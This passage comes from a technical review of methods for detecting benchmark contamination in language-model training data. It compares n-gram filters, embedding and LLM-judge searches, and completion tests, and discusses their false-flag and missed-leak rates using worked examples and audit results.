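4. Flag a document if it contains at least three of the remaining 13-grams and they make up at least 0.1% of its own distinct 13-grams.

Dropping stop words reduces "at the end of the day" to "end day". A 13-gram of the remaining words spans much more of the original text, so it is less likely to match by accident. Dropping stop words also keeps some small edits from affecting the check, such as replacing "that" with "which" in the river question. But only about five words of that question remain, too few for a 13-gram, so the scan can't flag it falsely or find a real copy.

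The subtraction step is meant to remove template text, since fixed wording that occurs in both the training and test halves of a benchmark is not evidence that the test half leaked. But when a test question closely resembles a training question, as some in MATH do, the step also removes much of the wording that would identify the test question.

The last step flags a document only if it contains a shared run of at least 15 words, not counting stop words, or several shorter runs. Long documents need far more overlap. A book with 100,000 distinct 13-grams would need 100 matches, which is more than most test questions contain, so a book that reprints one question would usually not be flagged.

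The scan measured overlap and deleted nothing. Of 345.7 million documents, it flagged 186 for HellaSwag and five for PIQA, but 341,554 for HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the matches with code benchmarks to common snippets in public source code. That is plausible because the remedies are designed for prose and do little about programming idioms. They also removed every test problem with at least one matching 13-gram and scored their model again. MBPP shrank from 500 problems to 331, and the score stayed at 38%. GSM8K lost 84 of its 1,319 problems, and the score went from 53% to 54%. False flags would explain these small changes, but so would real copies that didn't help the model. The remaining problems could also include some with reworded copies in the training data.

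### Scoring one document at a time

Ai2's filter is an open-source program called decon, and the appendix to *Olmo 3* adapts its documentation. The program builds an index of all the n-grams in the benchmarks, five tokens long by default, and looks up n-grams from each training document in it. When it finds one, it extends the match in both directions and carries on past small differences until it has counted 11 misses. Extremely common n-grams can't start a match, although they can be part of one. The program then calculates the overlap between that stretch of the document and the benchmark item:

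O = (sum of idf over the item's n-grams that occur in the document) / (sum of idf over all the item's n-grams)

Idf (inverse document frequency) is a weight that is larger for rarer n-grams. The index holds only benchmark items, so rarity is apparently measured within the benchmarks, not on the web. This helps with templated items, because a sentence that hundreds of items share gets little weight. It helps less with formulaic text, because a phrase that is common on the web but appears in only one test item keeps its full weight.

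The program scores the question, answer and passage separately and combines them:

| Parts of the item | Question | Answer | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.00 | – | – |
| Question and answer | 0.75 | 0.25 | – |
| Question and passage | 0.85 | – | 0.15 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A copied Wikipedia passage therefore contributes very little by itself. This removes the largest group of false flags in the GPT-3 and FLAN audits, where the corpus contained the passages of reading-comprehension items but not the questions. If a question has N distinct n-grams and N is below 20, the program multiplies the question's weight by 0.5 + 0.5N/20 and shifts the difference to the other parts. If an item has an answer, the program also requires the answer to appear near the question.

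Take the river question again, with "the Mississippi" as its answer. Its 12 tokens contain eight 5-grams, and the travel page about New York shares seven of them. Suppose that many benchmark questions begin "What is the name of the", so the first two 5-grams have a weight of 1 and the other six a weight of 5. Then

O = (2 × 1 + 5 × 5) / (2 × 1 + 6 × 5) = 27/32 = 0.84

With N = 8, the question's weight falls from 0.75 to 0.525, and the answer's rises to 0.475 if it receives the whole difference. The travel page doesn't mention the Mississippi, so it scores 0.84 × 0.525 = 0.44, and the missing answer rules out a flag anyway. An exact copy with the answer scores 1. A leaked copy with "which" instead of "that" keeps only three of the 5-grams, so its overlap is 7/32, or 0.22, and it scores only 0.59 even with the answer beside it.

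The 120-token contract clause, a long item, scores 0.82 under Llama 2's rule, which adds up fragments from seven contracts. But decon scores each document separately, so the best match is a single contract with 10 of the clause's 116 5-grams, an overlap of 0.09 if all 5-grams have equal weight. The leaked copy with five changed words keeps 91 of them, an overlap of 0.78, provided that the search continues past each change.

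The documentation then adjusts the overlap for length, on the grounds that short texts are less informative and should have to match more closely. With L as the length in tokens and the default settings, the formula is

- O′ = O, if L is 20 or less
- O′ = O × (1 − 0.2 × (L − 20)/30), if L is between 20 and 50
- O′ = 0.8 × O, if L is 50 or more

As printed, this does the opposite of what the text describes. The river question keeps its 0.84, while the edited copy of the clause falls from 0.78 to 0.63, and even a perfect copy of the clause gets only 0.8. The names of both length settings begin with "perfect_match_decay", which suggests that the factor should multiply the *required* overlap. If so, a requirement of 0.85 would stay at 0.85 for the river question but drop to 0.68 for the clause, and the edited copy's 0.78 would exceed it. A separate penalty lowers the final scores of items with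 little total text, except for perfect matches.

### What the new filters remove

In 2026, *K2-Horizon* used decon on a corpus of trillions of tokens. It lengthened the question n-grams from 5 tokens to 8 and removed documents that scored 0.85 or higher, so an 8-token match starts a comparison but doesn't by itself remove a document. It scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed documents only for the 18 on which it reports results.

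The main count is 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, where each match pairs a document with a test item. About 172,000 of the matches (87%) score at least 0.95, so most of the deleted documents contain nearly exact copies. MMLU and MMLU-Pro account for 85% of the matches. For an extended version of HumanEval with the same 164 problems, the filter removed 341 documents. The MixtureVitae scan flagged about a thousand times as many in a corpus roughly a hundredth the size. The two corpora contain different code, but a gap that large must come mainly from the rules, because the filter requires most of the item to match and the MixtureVitae scan requires only a few shared runs of text.

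*FLUX* (2026), a report on another training corpus, describes a similar result. Its developers ran decon on about 62 million documents and marked 243 for removal. Such figures are shares of documents, so they are not directly comparable with the much higher flag rates of earlier audits. A few documents can hold much of a benchmark. In FLUX, 117 documents together contained 322 MMLU items.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of several rules for both false flags and missed items. The chosen rule removes a document if it contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-grams of any test item. For each of the two invented items, the table shows what share of the item's n-grams of each length appear in the best-matching document, with all n-grams weighted equally and the answer left out.

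| n-gram length | River question, unseen | River question, leaked with one change | Contract clause, unseen | Contract clause, leaked with five changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens (decon's default) | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| 8 tokens (K2-Horizon) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| 13 tokens (Beam) | no 13-gram | no 13-gram | 0.02 | 0.40 |

For the clause, the leaked copy scores far above the unseen one at every length, so a suitable threshold can separate them. Beam's 30% does, but K2-Horizon's 0.85 would miss the edited copy, which scores 0.65. That copy would narrowly go unflagged even if decon lowers the threshold for long items to 0.68. For the river question, no threshold can work because the unseen question scores higher than the leaked one. Including the answer in decon's full score corrects the order (0.44 for the unseen question and 0.59 for the leaked one), but both remain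 below 0.85.

### Short items

Some developers treat short matches separately because such matches are weak evidence of contamination. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) reports on a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Its developers removed the proofs and theorem names from their data and searched for identical theorem statements. They automatically counted a match if the statement had at least 20 tokens and 80 characters. A shorter statement counted automatically only if the raw text was identical or its source was documented. For problems in ordinary language, they required a match of the complete statement and at least 12 content tokens, and set looser matches aside for manual review. They confirmed overlaps with 16 of the 244 problems in the benchmark miniF2F.

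Before the *Hubble* project's developers deliberately inserted test items into training data, they had to make sure the items were not already there. For longer texts, they deleted the matching documents. Test items were usually so short that deleting every document that contained the same wording could have removed too much of the corpus, so they dropped the matching items instead.

*Infini-gram mini* keeps the short items but searches for 50-character strings from the question. The river question has 61 characters and yields three such strings. The New York page contains only the first, because the other two extend into "Orleans". The question therefore scores 33%, which counts as "suspicious" but not "dirty". However, all three strings include "that", so the leaked copy with "which" scores zero.

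A question shorter than 50 characters can still match by accident. "Where do you buy vegetables?", from a benchmark of commonsense questions, occurs in the corpus on a page of unrelated sentences. Across the benchmarks as a whole, though, the method produces few false flags, and some of its flag rates are still high. In DCLM-baseline, it classed 32.6% of ARC-Challenge and 27.7% of MMLU as dirty. For 82.6% of the dirty items in that corpus, the language model that sorted them found the question and correct answer together, exactly as in the benchmark. Stock wording can't explain these rates, which are evidence of real exposure for any model trained on that text.

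### Measuring the false flags

A contamination check has two error rates, the share of uncontaminated items it flags and the share of its flags that are false. A control set of items known to be unseen measures the first, and a review of the matches measures the second. In Infini-gram mini's review, few of the items labelled dirty were coincidental matches. For another 11% to 30%, depending on the corpus, the question appeared without its answer, and auditors may disagree about whether those items are contaminated.

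Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide a control for the first rate in *WirelessMathBench-XL*. Their benchmark has 4,027 mathematics problems from research papers on wireless communication. They searched for each problem's 13-grams, counted in tokens, in RedPajama-arXiv, a collection of about 1.6 million scientific papers that ends in March 2023. Many of the source papers are newer, so they can't be in the collection. The table gives the flag rate on the 800 test problems under an any-match rule.

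| n (tokens) | Problems from papers after the collection ends | Problems from earlier papers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64.5% | 74.9% |
| 10 | 23.6% | 29.2% |
| 12 | 6.8% | 7.2% |
| 13 | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| 15 | 1.3% | 1.0% |

At n = 8, the check flags nearly two thirds of the problems from newer papers, whose text it could not have found. Definitions and assumptions recur so often in technical writing that an 8-token match is almost no evidence of copying. Raising n to 13 removes most of these flags, but the rest are still mainly accidental. The check then flags 30 of the 800 problems, and the rates imply that roughly 18 of those come from the newer papers. If older papers had the same accidental rate, another six flags would be accidental, leaving about six that might reflect a real copy.

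The researchers call their measure a proxy for accidental matches, not a general false-positive rate. A newer paper can repeat a paragraph from an older one by the same authors, so the text may be in the collection even when the newer paper isn't. The rate also applies only to this field and this corpus. But the method requires few resources, and evaluators could use it to choose n for any benchmark with dated sources before looking at a model's scores.

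### Paraphrases

Almost every change described so far makes a match harder to obtain, and so makes a leaked item easier to miss. In 2023, Yang and colleagues used rephrased test items to show how much a model can gain from text that an overlap check doesn't flag. The K2-Horizon developers write that their filter won't find an item that someone has paraphrased or translated. They report that 87% of matches are nearly exact, which is reassuring about false flags but doesn't show how many leaked items the filter missed.

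Developers who don't intend to cheat also face this risk. In February 2026, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues reported in *soft contamination* that Olmo 3's training data contained semantic duplicates, texts with the same content in different words, for 78% of the problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. They also found that training on such duplicates raised benchmark scores. These duplicates count as contamination if the term means that enough of an item is present to help. A developer could run a careful filter, report that it removed a tiny fraction of the data, and still publish an inflated score.

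The problem may well be growing, because developers now use language models to rewrite text for training. About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pre-training data are synthetic. When a model rewrites a web page that contains a test question, it paraphrases the question, and an n-gram search is likely to miss the paraphrase.

The 78% figure may overstate leakage, because contest problems reuse a limited stock of ideas and two authors can set the same task independently. It also doesn't measure how much the duplicates raised Olmo 3's scores. One duplicate among trillions of tokens should have a smaller effect than deliberate training on many, and Bordt and colleagues' models forgot most of what they had gained from exact copies. These are reasons to doubt the size of the inflation, but a stricter n-gram rule does nothing to measure or reduce it.

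### Why the two errors need different tools

Suppose a training corpus contains two versions of the quilt problem. The first changes 12 square feet to 20, so it shares 49 of 50 tokens with the test item but has a different answer. The second keeps the numbers but retells the problem in completely different words, so it gives away the answer even though it may share no run of five tokens with the test item. Any overlap threshold low enough to catch the second also flags the first. Changing n or the weights doesn't alter this, because the score measures wording rather than whether the two problems are the same.

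Searching by meaning finds more paraphrases but also has trouble with templates. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways. It searches for sequences that approximately match a query, allowing for substituted, inserted and deleted words, and finds contamination that exact searches miss. When two sequences differ by a single word, their similarity score is the similarity of the two differing words. "Gold medal" and "bronze medals", where both words differ, score about 0.62. This method would catch a copy that has "which" in place of "that". But numbers tend to have similar vectors, as do city names, so a problem with a changed number or a question about a different city may also score highly.

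*What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) measured this trade-off for 16 public collections of mathematics problems with checkable answers, which are used in a later stage of training. The study compared 1.67 million training items with six benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH-500. Two reviewers judged 594 pairs of training and test problems without knowing which rules had flagged them. They counted problems that shared a template but had different numbers as separate problems. In the table, similarity is the cosine similarity between embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a whole problem. Each similarity rule also includes the matches from the n-gram rule. The percentages come from collections and test questions held out for a final check.

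| Rule for removing a training item | Items removed | Flagged pairs that were correct | Known exposed pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or nearly exact match | 82 | 100% | 7% |
| Exact match or high n-gram overlap | 1,021 | 70% | 30% |
| Similarity of at least 0.95 | 1,491 | 82% | 63% |
| Similarity of at least 0.90 | 2,720 | 67% | 88% |
| Similarity of at least 0.80 | 16,067 | 16% | 99% |
| Language model judges unclear pairs | 1,314 | 98% | 98% |

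No similarity threshold reached 90% on both measures. In a separate sample of 80 training items, the reviewers examined every match for each item, because an item with one false match may also have a real one. The 0.80 rule would have removed 59 of the 80 items, 52 of them wrongly. The n-gram rule was also unreliable on the other part of the data, where only 18% of the pairs it flagged were correct (not shown in the table). Many of these collections consist of variations on a few templates, so a rule's error rate depends heavily on the collection.

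The last rule did much better because it splits detection into two steps. N-gram and embedding searches with loose thresholds first propose candidates, which keeps missed items low. A language model then reads most of the unclear pairs and decides whether they are the same problem, which keeps false flags low. Yang and colleagues had proposed a similar design in 2023, which uses embeddings to retrieve the training items most similar to each test item, then has a strong language model judge each one. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a model for computer security, also combines methods, using exact matches for verbatim copies, 8-grams for partial ones and embeddings for paraphrases.

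In Xin's study, the judge's rule removed only six items from the sample of 80, with no confirmed mistakes and one case that the reviewers couldn't settle. The 98% in the last column covers only pairs that at least one of the searches had proposed, so it leaves out any paraphrase that all of them missed. The study trained no models, so it doesn't show whether better filtering changes scores.

The main obstacle to using this method on a whole pre-training corpus is the computation it requires. In Xin's study, the searches reduced about 3.3 billion possible pairs to 21,796 candidates, few enough for a language model to read. A web corpus has thousands of times as many documents, and embedding them all takes a lot of computation. SoftMatcha 2 may offer a faster first step, since it can search 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds per query, although its index for that corpus takes 21.6 terabytes.

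## 2025 and 2026: short endings in tests that ask the model to complete an item

All of these rules need access to the training data, which most developers don't release. Outside researchers can use a completion test instead. They give the model the first part of a benchmark item, let it continue by picking the most probable token at each step, and compare the continuation with the real ending. If the model reproduces the ending, the test flags the item, on the assumption that the model must have seen it before.

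Take an invented problem in the style of the AIME, an American school mathematics contest:

*A jar holds 6 red and 9 blue marbles. Ana draws 4 marbles at random without replacement. The probability that she draws more red marbles than blue is m/n, where m and n are relatively prime positive integers. Find m+n.*

The problem has 40 words if "m/n" and "m+n" count as one each. A model given the first 60% sees the text up to "more red" and has to supply the remaining 16 words. It might write the correct ending except for saying "than blue marbles" instead of "than blue".

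The strictest way to score this is exact match, which requires the continuation to begin with the real ending, word for word. The extra "marbles" means that the problem isn't flagged. A looser score, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest common subsequence (shared words in the same order, with gaps allowed). If the continuation is cut to the length of the real ending, the score is

ROUGE-L = words in the longest common subsequence / words in the ending

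The score here is 15/16, or 0.94, which is above the usual threshold of 0.75. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) used that threshold as a lenient criterion in an earlier test of this kind. The test therefore flags the problem, although a model that had only read other contest problems could have written the same ending.

### More than half of MATH-500

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made the test prominent. It investigated why reinforcement learning, which trains a model further by rewarding its answers, improved Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, while Llama models gained little or nothing. Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5 had seen the problems and that the extra training helped it retrieve the answers. The table shows how many endings two of the models reproduced exactly.

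| Model and benchmark | 80% of the problem shown | 60% shown | 40% shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of the completions are very hard to explain without memorization. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B continued with "2²⁴ a perfect nth power", as in the benchmark, though nothing in the opening suggests that number. Llama 3.1 8B produced a different problem. When Wu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B 60% of each problem, it also answered 53.6% of them correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

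However, the AIME 2025 results are a reason for caution. The contest took place in February 2025, after both models were released, yet when shown 80% of each problem, one model completed five of the 30 exactly and the other completed three.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on more models in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They describe the test as "high-precision" and recommend it as part of a minimum standard for evaluation. They acknowledge that templated mathematics may be easier to complete, so they also tested SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that they treat as unseen. With 80% of each question shown, Qwen2.5-32B completed 23.1% of the questions exactly and a Llama model completed 19.9%. They take the small difference as evidence that Qwen has no general advantage at completing text. This is reasonable, but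 if the questions really were unseen, the test falsely flagged about a fifth of them.

### Flags by the number of words left

Neither study measured how often the test flags items a model can't have seen. In November 2026, Anand measured this for seven models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters: two Qwen2.5 models, two Qwen3 models, one Olmo 3 model and two of DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, which are further-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math. The table shows the flag rates on MATH-500 for the largest model of each family, when the model was given 60% of each problem and the ROUGE-L threshold was 0.75.

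| Words left | Problems | Qwen2.5-7B | R1-Distill 7B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 178 | 31.5% | 15.7% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| 9 to 14 | 162 | 22.8% | 9.9% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| 15 to 24 | 105 | 16.2% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| 25 or more | 55 | 5.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The smaller models show the same decline. Endings of eight words or fewer account for 49% to 73% of each model's flags. Such endings are also common. After a 60% cut, 36% of the problems have eight words or fewer left, and after an 80% cut, 73% do.

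Imperfect memory would also produce this decline, so the decline doesn't prove that the flags on short endings are false. A model that recalls each word of a leaked problem with 95% probability has about a 66% chance of reproducing an eight-word ending exactly, but only a 28% chance of reproducing a 25-word ending. Still, five of the seven models reproduced none of the 55 longest endings well enough to be flagged, which makes their many flags on short endings look doubtful.

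### Problems newer than the models

Anand used the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and the 30 of AIME 2026 as controls that the models were known not to have seen. Testing seven models on all 60 problems gives 420 trials.

| Share of the problem shown | Flagged by ROUGE-L | Flagged by exact match | Flagged by exact match, AIME 2026 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 13.1% | 8.6% | 6.2% |

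AIME answers are whole numbers, so when a solution is a fraction m/n, the required answer is m + n. Only "n are relatively prime positive integers. Find m+n" is left when 80% of the marble problem is shown. A model that has learned the contest's style can produce this ending without having seen the problem. In Anand's controls, the remainder was often only a short request such as "Find m+n".

AIME 2025 is an imperfect control because the two Qwen3 models and Olmo 3 are recent enough to have trained on it. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new contests, also found web pages that may contain problems similar to six of the 30. The last column therefore gives AIME 2026 alone, which is newer than all seven models. Exact match with 80% shown still produced 13 flags in 210 trials (6.2%), with at least one for every model. The rate for AIME 2025 was higher, at 11.0%, perhaps because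 some models had been exposed to the problems or because the endings were easier to guess.

With 80% of each problem shown, Olmo 3 exactly completed 11.0% of MATH-500 and 11.7% of the AIME problems. Without such controls, an auditor could easily mistake the MATH-500 result for evidence of 55 leaked problems.

Wu and colleagues' main result is much more reliable because it used exact match with 60% of each problem shown, a setting that produced no false flags in 420 trials. Those trials used AIME problems, which tend to be longer than MATH-500 problems and so may leave longer endings, which would understate the false-flag rate on MATH-500. Other models' results on MATH-500 give a rough upper limit. At the same setting, the five models outside the Qwen2.5 family in Anand's audit completed between 1.2% and 3.0% of the endings, and Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% in the earlier study. Even if all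 of those completions were false flags, the highest false-flag rate would be 3.8%, about a fourteenth of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 54.6% completion rate.

### Endings that follow from their own beginnings

"Find m+n" suggests that false flags come from wording that many problems share. Before running the main experiment, Anand predicted that such wording would account for at least 30% of the flags on MATH-500. It accounted for 21%, or about 80 of the 384 flags across the seven models.

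Anand measured this with a permutation test. For each flag, Anand compared the model's continuation with similar-length endings from other problems and found the 99th percentile of the ROUGE-L scores. If the continuation's score against its own problem's ending was no higher than that, the flag counted as explained by shared wording, because the benchmark's general style can explain the match.

Suppose a model correctly ends a problem with "Express your answer as a common fraction". Several other problems end the same way, so the 99th percentile is likely to be 1 and the flag disappears. Now take another invented problem:

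*A rectangular garden pond is 12 metres long and has a perimeter of 30 metres. What is the area of the pond in square metres?*

The first 60% of the problem is its first sentence. A model could easily guess the question from it, because a rectangle's length and perimeter determine its area, and the sentence already mentions the pond and metres. The closest ending elsewhere might be "What is the area of the rug in square feet?", which shares 8 of the 10 words and scores 0.8. The correct continuation scores 1, so the item stays flagged even though the model has never seen the problem.

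Anand attributes most flags on short endings to predictable items, whose beginnings largely determine their endings. The permutation test alone can't establish this, because flags caused by memorization also survive it. The test may also miss some shared wording, such as a stock phrase that is common on the web but occurs in only one or two MATH-500 endings.

In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) propose a correction with a similar weakness. They compare the probability of an ending after its own beginning with its average probability after beginnings drawn at random from the training data. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that an ordinary test would label as memorised lost that label under the stricter test, because their endings were likely after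 many beginnings. This removes flags on common phrases, but the pond question would still look memorised because it is very likely after its own beginning and unlikely after a random one.

### Other models as a control

To account for predictable endings, Anand compared how different models completed the same problem. If the ending follows from the beginning, models from other families should also get close to it. Anand called a flag specific only if the flagged model scored at least 0.75 and the median score of models from other families was below 0.5. The families were Qwen2.5, R1-Distill, Qwen3 and Olmo 3.

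| Share of the problem shown | Qwen2.5-7B, all flags | Qwen2.5-7B, specific flags | Olmo 3 7B, all flags | Olmo 3 7B, specific flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13.0% | 9.8% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 22.6% | 11.4% | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 18.2% | 1.8% |

As the ending gets shorter, Qwen2.5-7B's total flag rate nearly triples, but its specific flags barely increase. The smaller Qwen2.5 model's specific rate also stays between 3.6% and 6.4%, while the other five models' rates stay between 0.2% and 3.4%. We would expect this if Qwen2.5 remembered some problems and most of the additional flags came from predictable endings.

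With 60% of the item shown, 116 of the 384 flags were specific. For the other 268, models from other families also came close to the ending. The benchmark's shared wording can explain at most about 80 of these, so at least about 188, nearly half of all the flags, have another cause.

Some of the removed flags could still be correct, because the comparison removes a correct flag if the other families have also seen the problem. Four of the five models compared with Qwen2.5 are related to Qwen, so the specific rate may be too low. It could also be too high if the distilled models, which were trained to produce long reasoning, tend to start solving a problem before they finish stating it.

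For Olmo 3, prediction seems to explain most of the flags. With 60% of each problem shown, ROUGE-L flagged 16 of the 163 problems for which Anand found no matching text in the corpus of OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor. It flagged only 1 of the 28 whose text occurs in DCLM-baseline. If the flags reflected memory, we would expect a higher rate among those 28, although Olmo 3's corpus may differ from OLMo 2's.

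### How long an ending needs to be

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that a model's ability to reproduce a text is evidence of memorization only if it reproduces that text more readily than comparable text it has never seen. They tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it, showing the model 50 tokens of each.

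When the model had to supply the next 10 tokens, it succeeded on 7.5% of the older passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones. Prediction alone would therefore explain roughly a quarter of its apparent memory of the older passages. When it had to supply 50 tokens, it succeeded on 0.74% of the older passages and only one of the newer ones, which turned out not to be new text.

Cooper and colleagues also used the probability that the model gives to each ending, and set the threshold so that only 0.1% of unseen passages would pass. A 10-token ending needed a probability above 0.95, while a 50-token ending needed only about 0.000009, because unseen endings of that length almost never score so high. After subtracting the expected false flags, they found evidence of memory in 2.6% of the older passages with long endings and 1.1% with short ones, even though the long endings gave fewer exact matches.

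Fifty tokens are about 37 words of ordinary text. When a model is shown 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the median ending is 11 words long, so most endings are short enough that it is hard to tell whether the model predicted them or remembered them. Anand recommends requiring endings of at least 15 words, which would exclude about two thirds of the problems at that setting.

Even a long match doesn't prove that the exact text was in the corpus. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model and collected about 150,000 passages of 50 tokens that it could complete from the first 25. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

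All the surviving passages whose origins the researchers traced had near-copies in the corpus. When the researchers deleted all text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage, only about 1% survived, and more of these were predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) uses the term "reconstruction" for cases like these, where a model reproduces a sequence from its pattern and may never have seen it.

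Liu and colleagues conclude that n-gram overlap is a poor definition of what a model has trained on. Cooper and colleagues object to using such results as evidence that completion tests are unreliable, because a model that trained on a near-copy has seen the content. By the same reasoning, a completion test would be right to flag a benchmark item if a near-copy of it had leaked. The clearer false flags are the few passages that the model completed from their pattern alone.

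### Too few controls, and contamination the test misses

Sixty controls are too few for precise error rates. With N controls, Cooper and colleagues' method can't guarantee a false-flag rate below 1/(N + 1), which is 0.02% for 5,000 passages, 1.6% for 60 problems and 3.2% for the 30 from AIME 2026. Anand's pooled rates are more precise than those for single models, but every model was tested on the same problems, so the 420 trials aren't fully independent. The audit also covers only mathematics and doesn't include the base models that Wu and colleagues tested, which hadn't been trained further to follow instructions.

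That last difference matters because further training can hide memorization. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B before and after such training. When shown 60% of each problem, the base model completed 43.6% of MATH-500 exactly, while the later version completed only 7.4%. The later version was built from the base model, so its training history includes the problems the base model was trained on.

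The distilled models show an even larger drop. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the endings, but the 7-billion-parameter distilled model built on it completed only 2.6%. The distilled model may have lost the exact wording but kept any advantage gained from training on the problems. Anand calls the result consistent with missed contamination but not proof of it, because the audit didn't measure whether the distilled models' scores were inflated. Still, an auditor who tested only the distilled model would have had little reason to suspect that its base model could complete more than half the endings.
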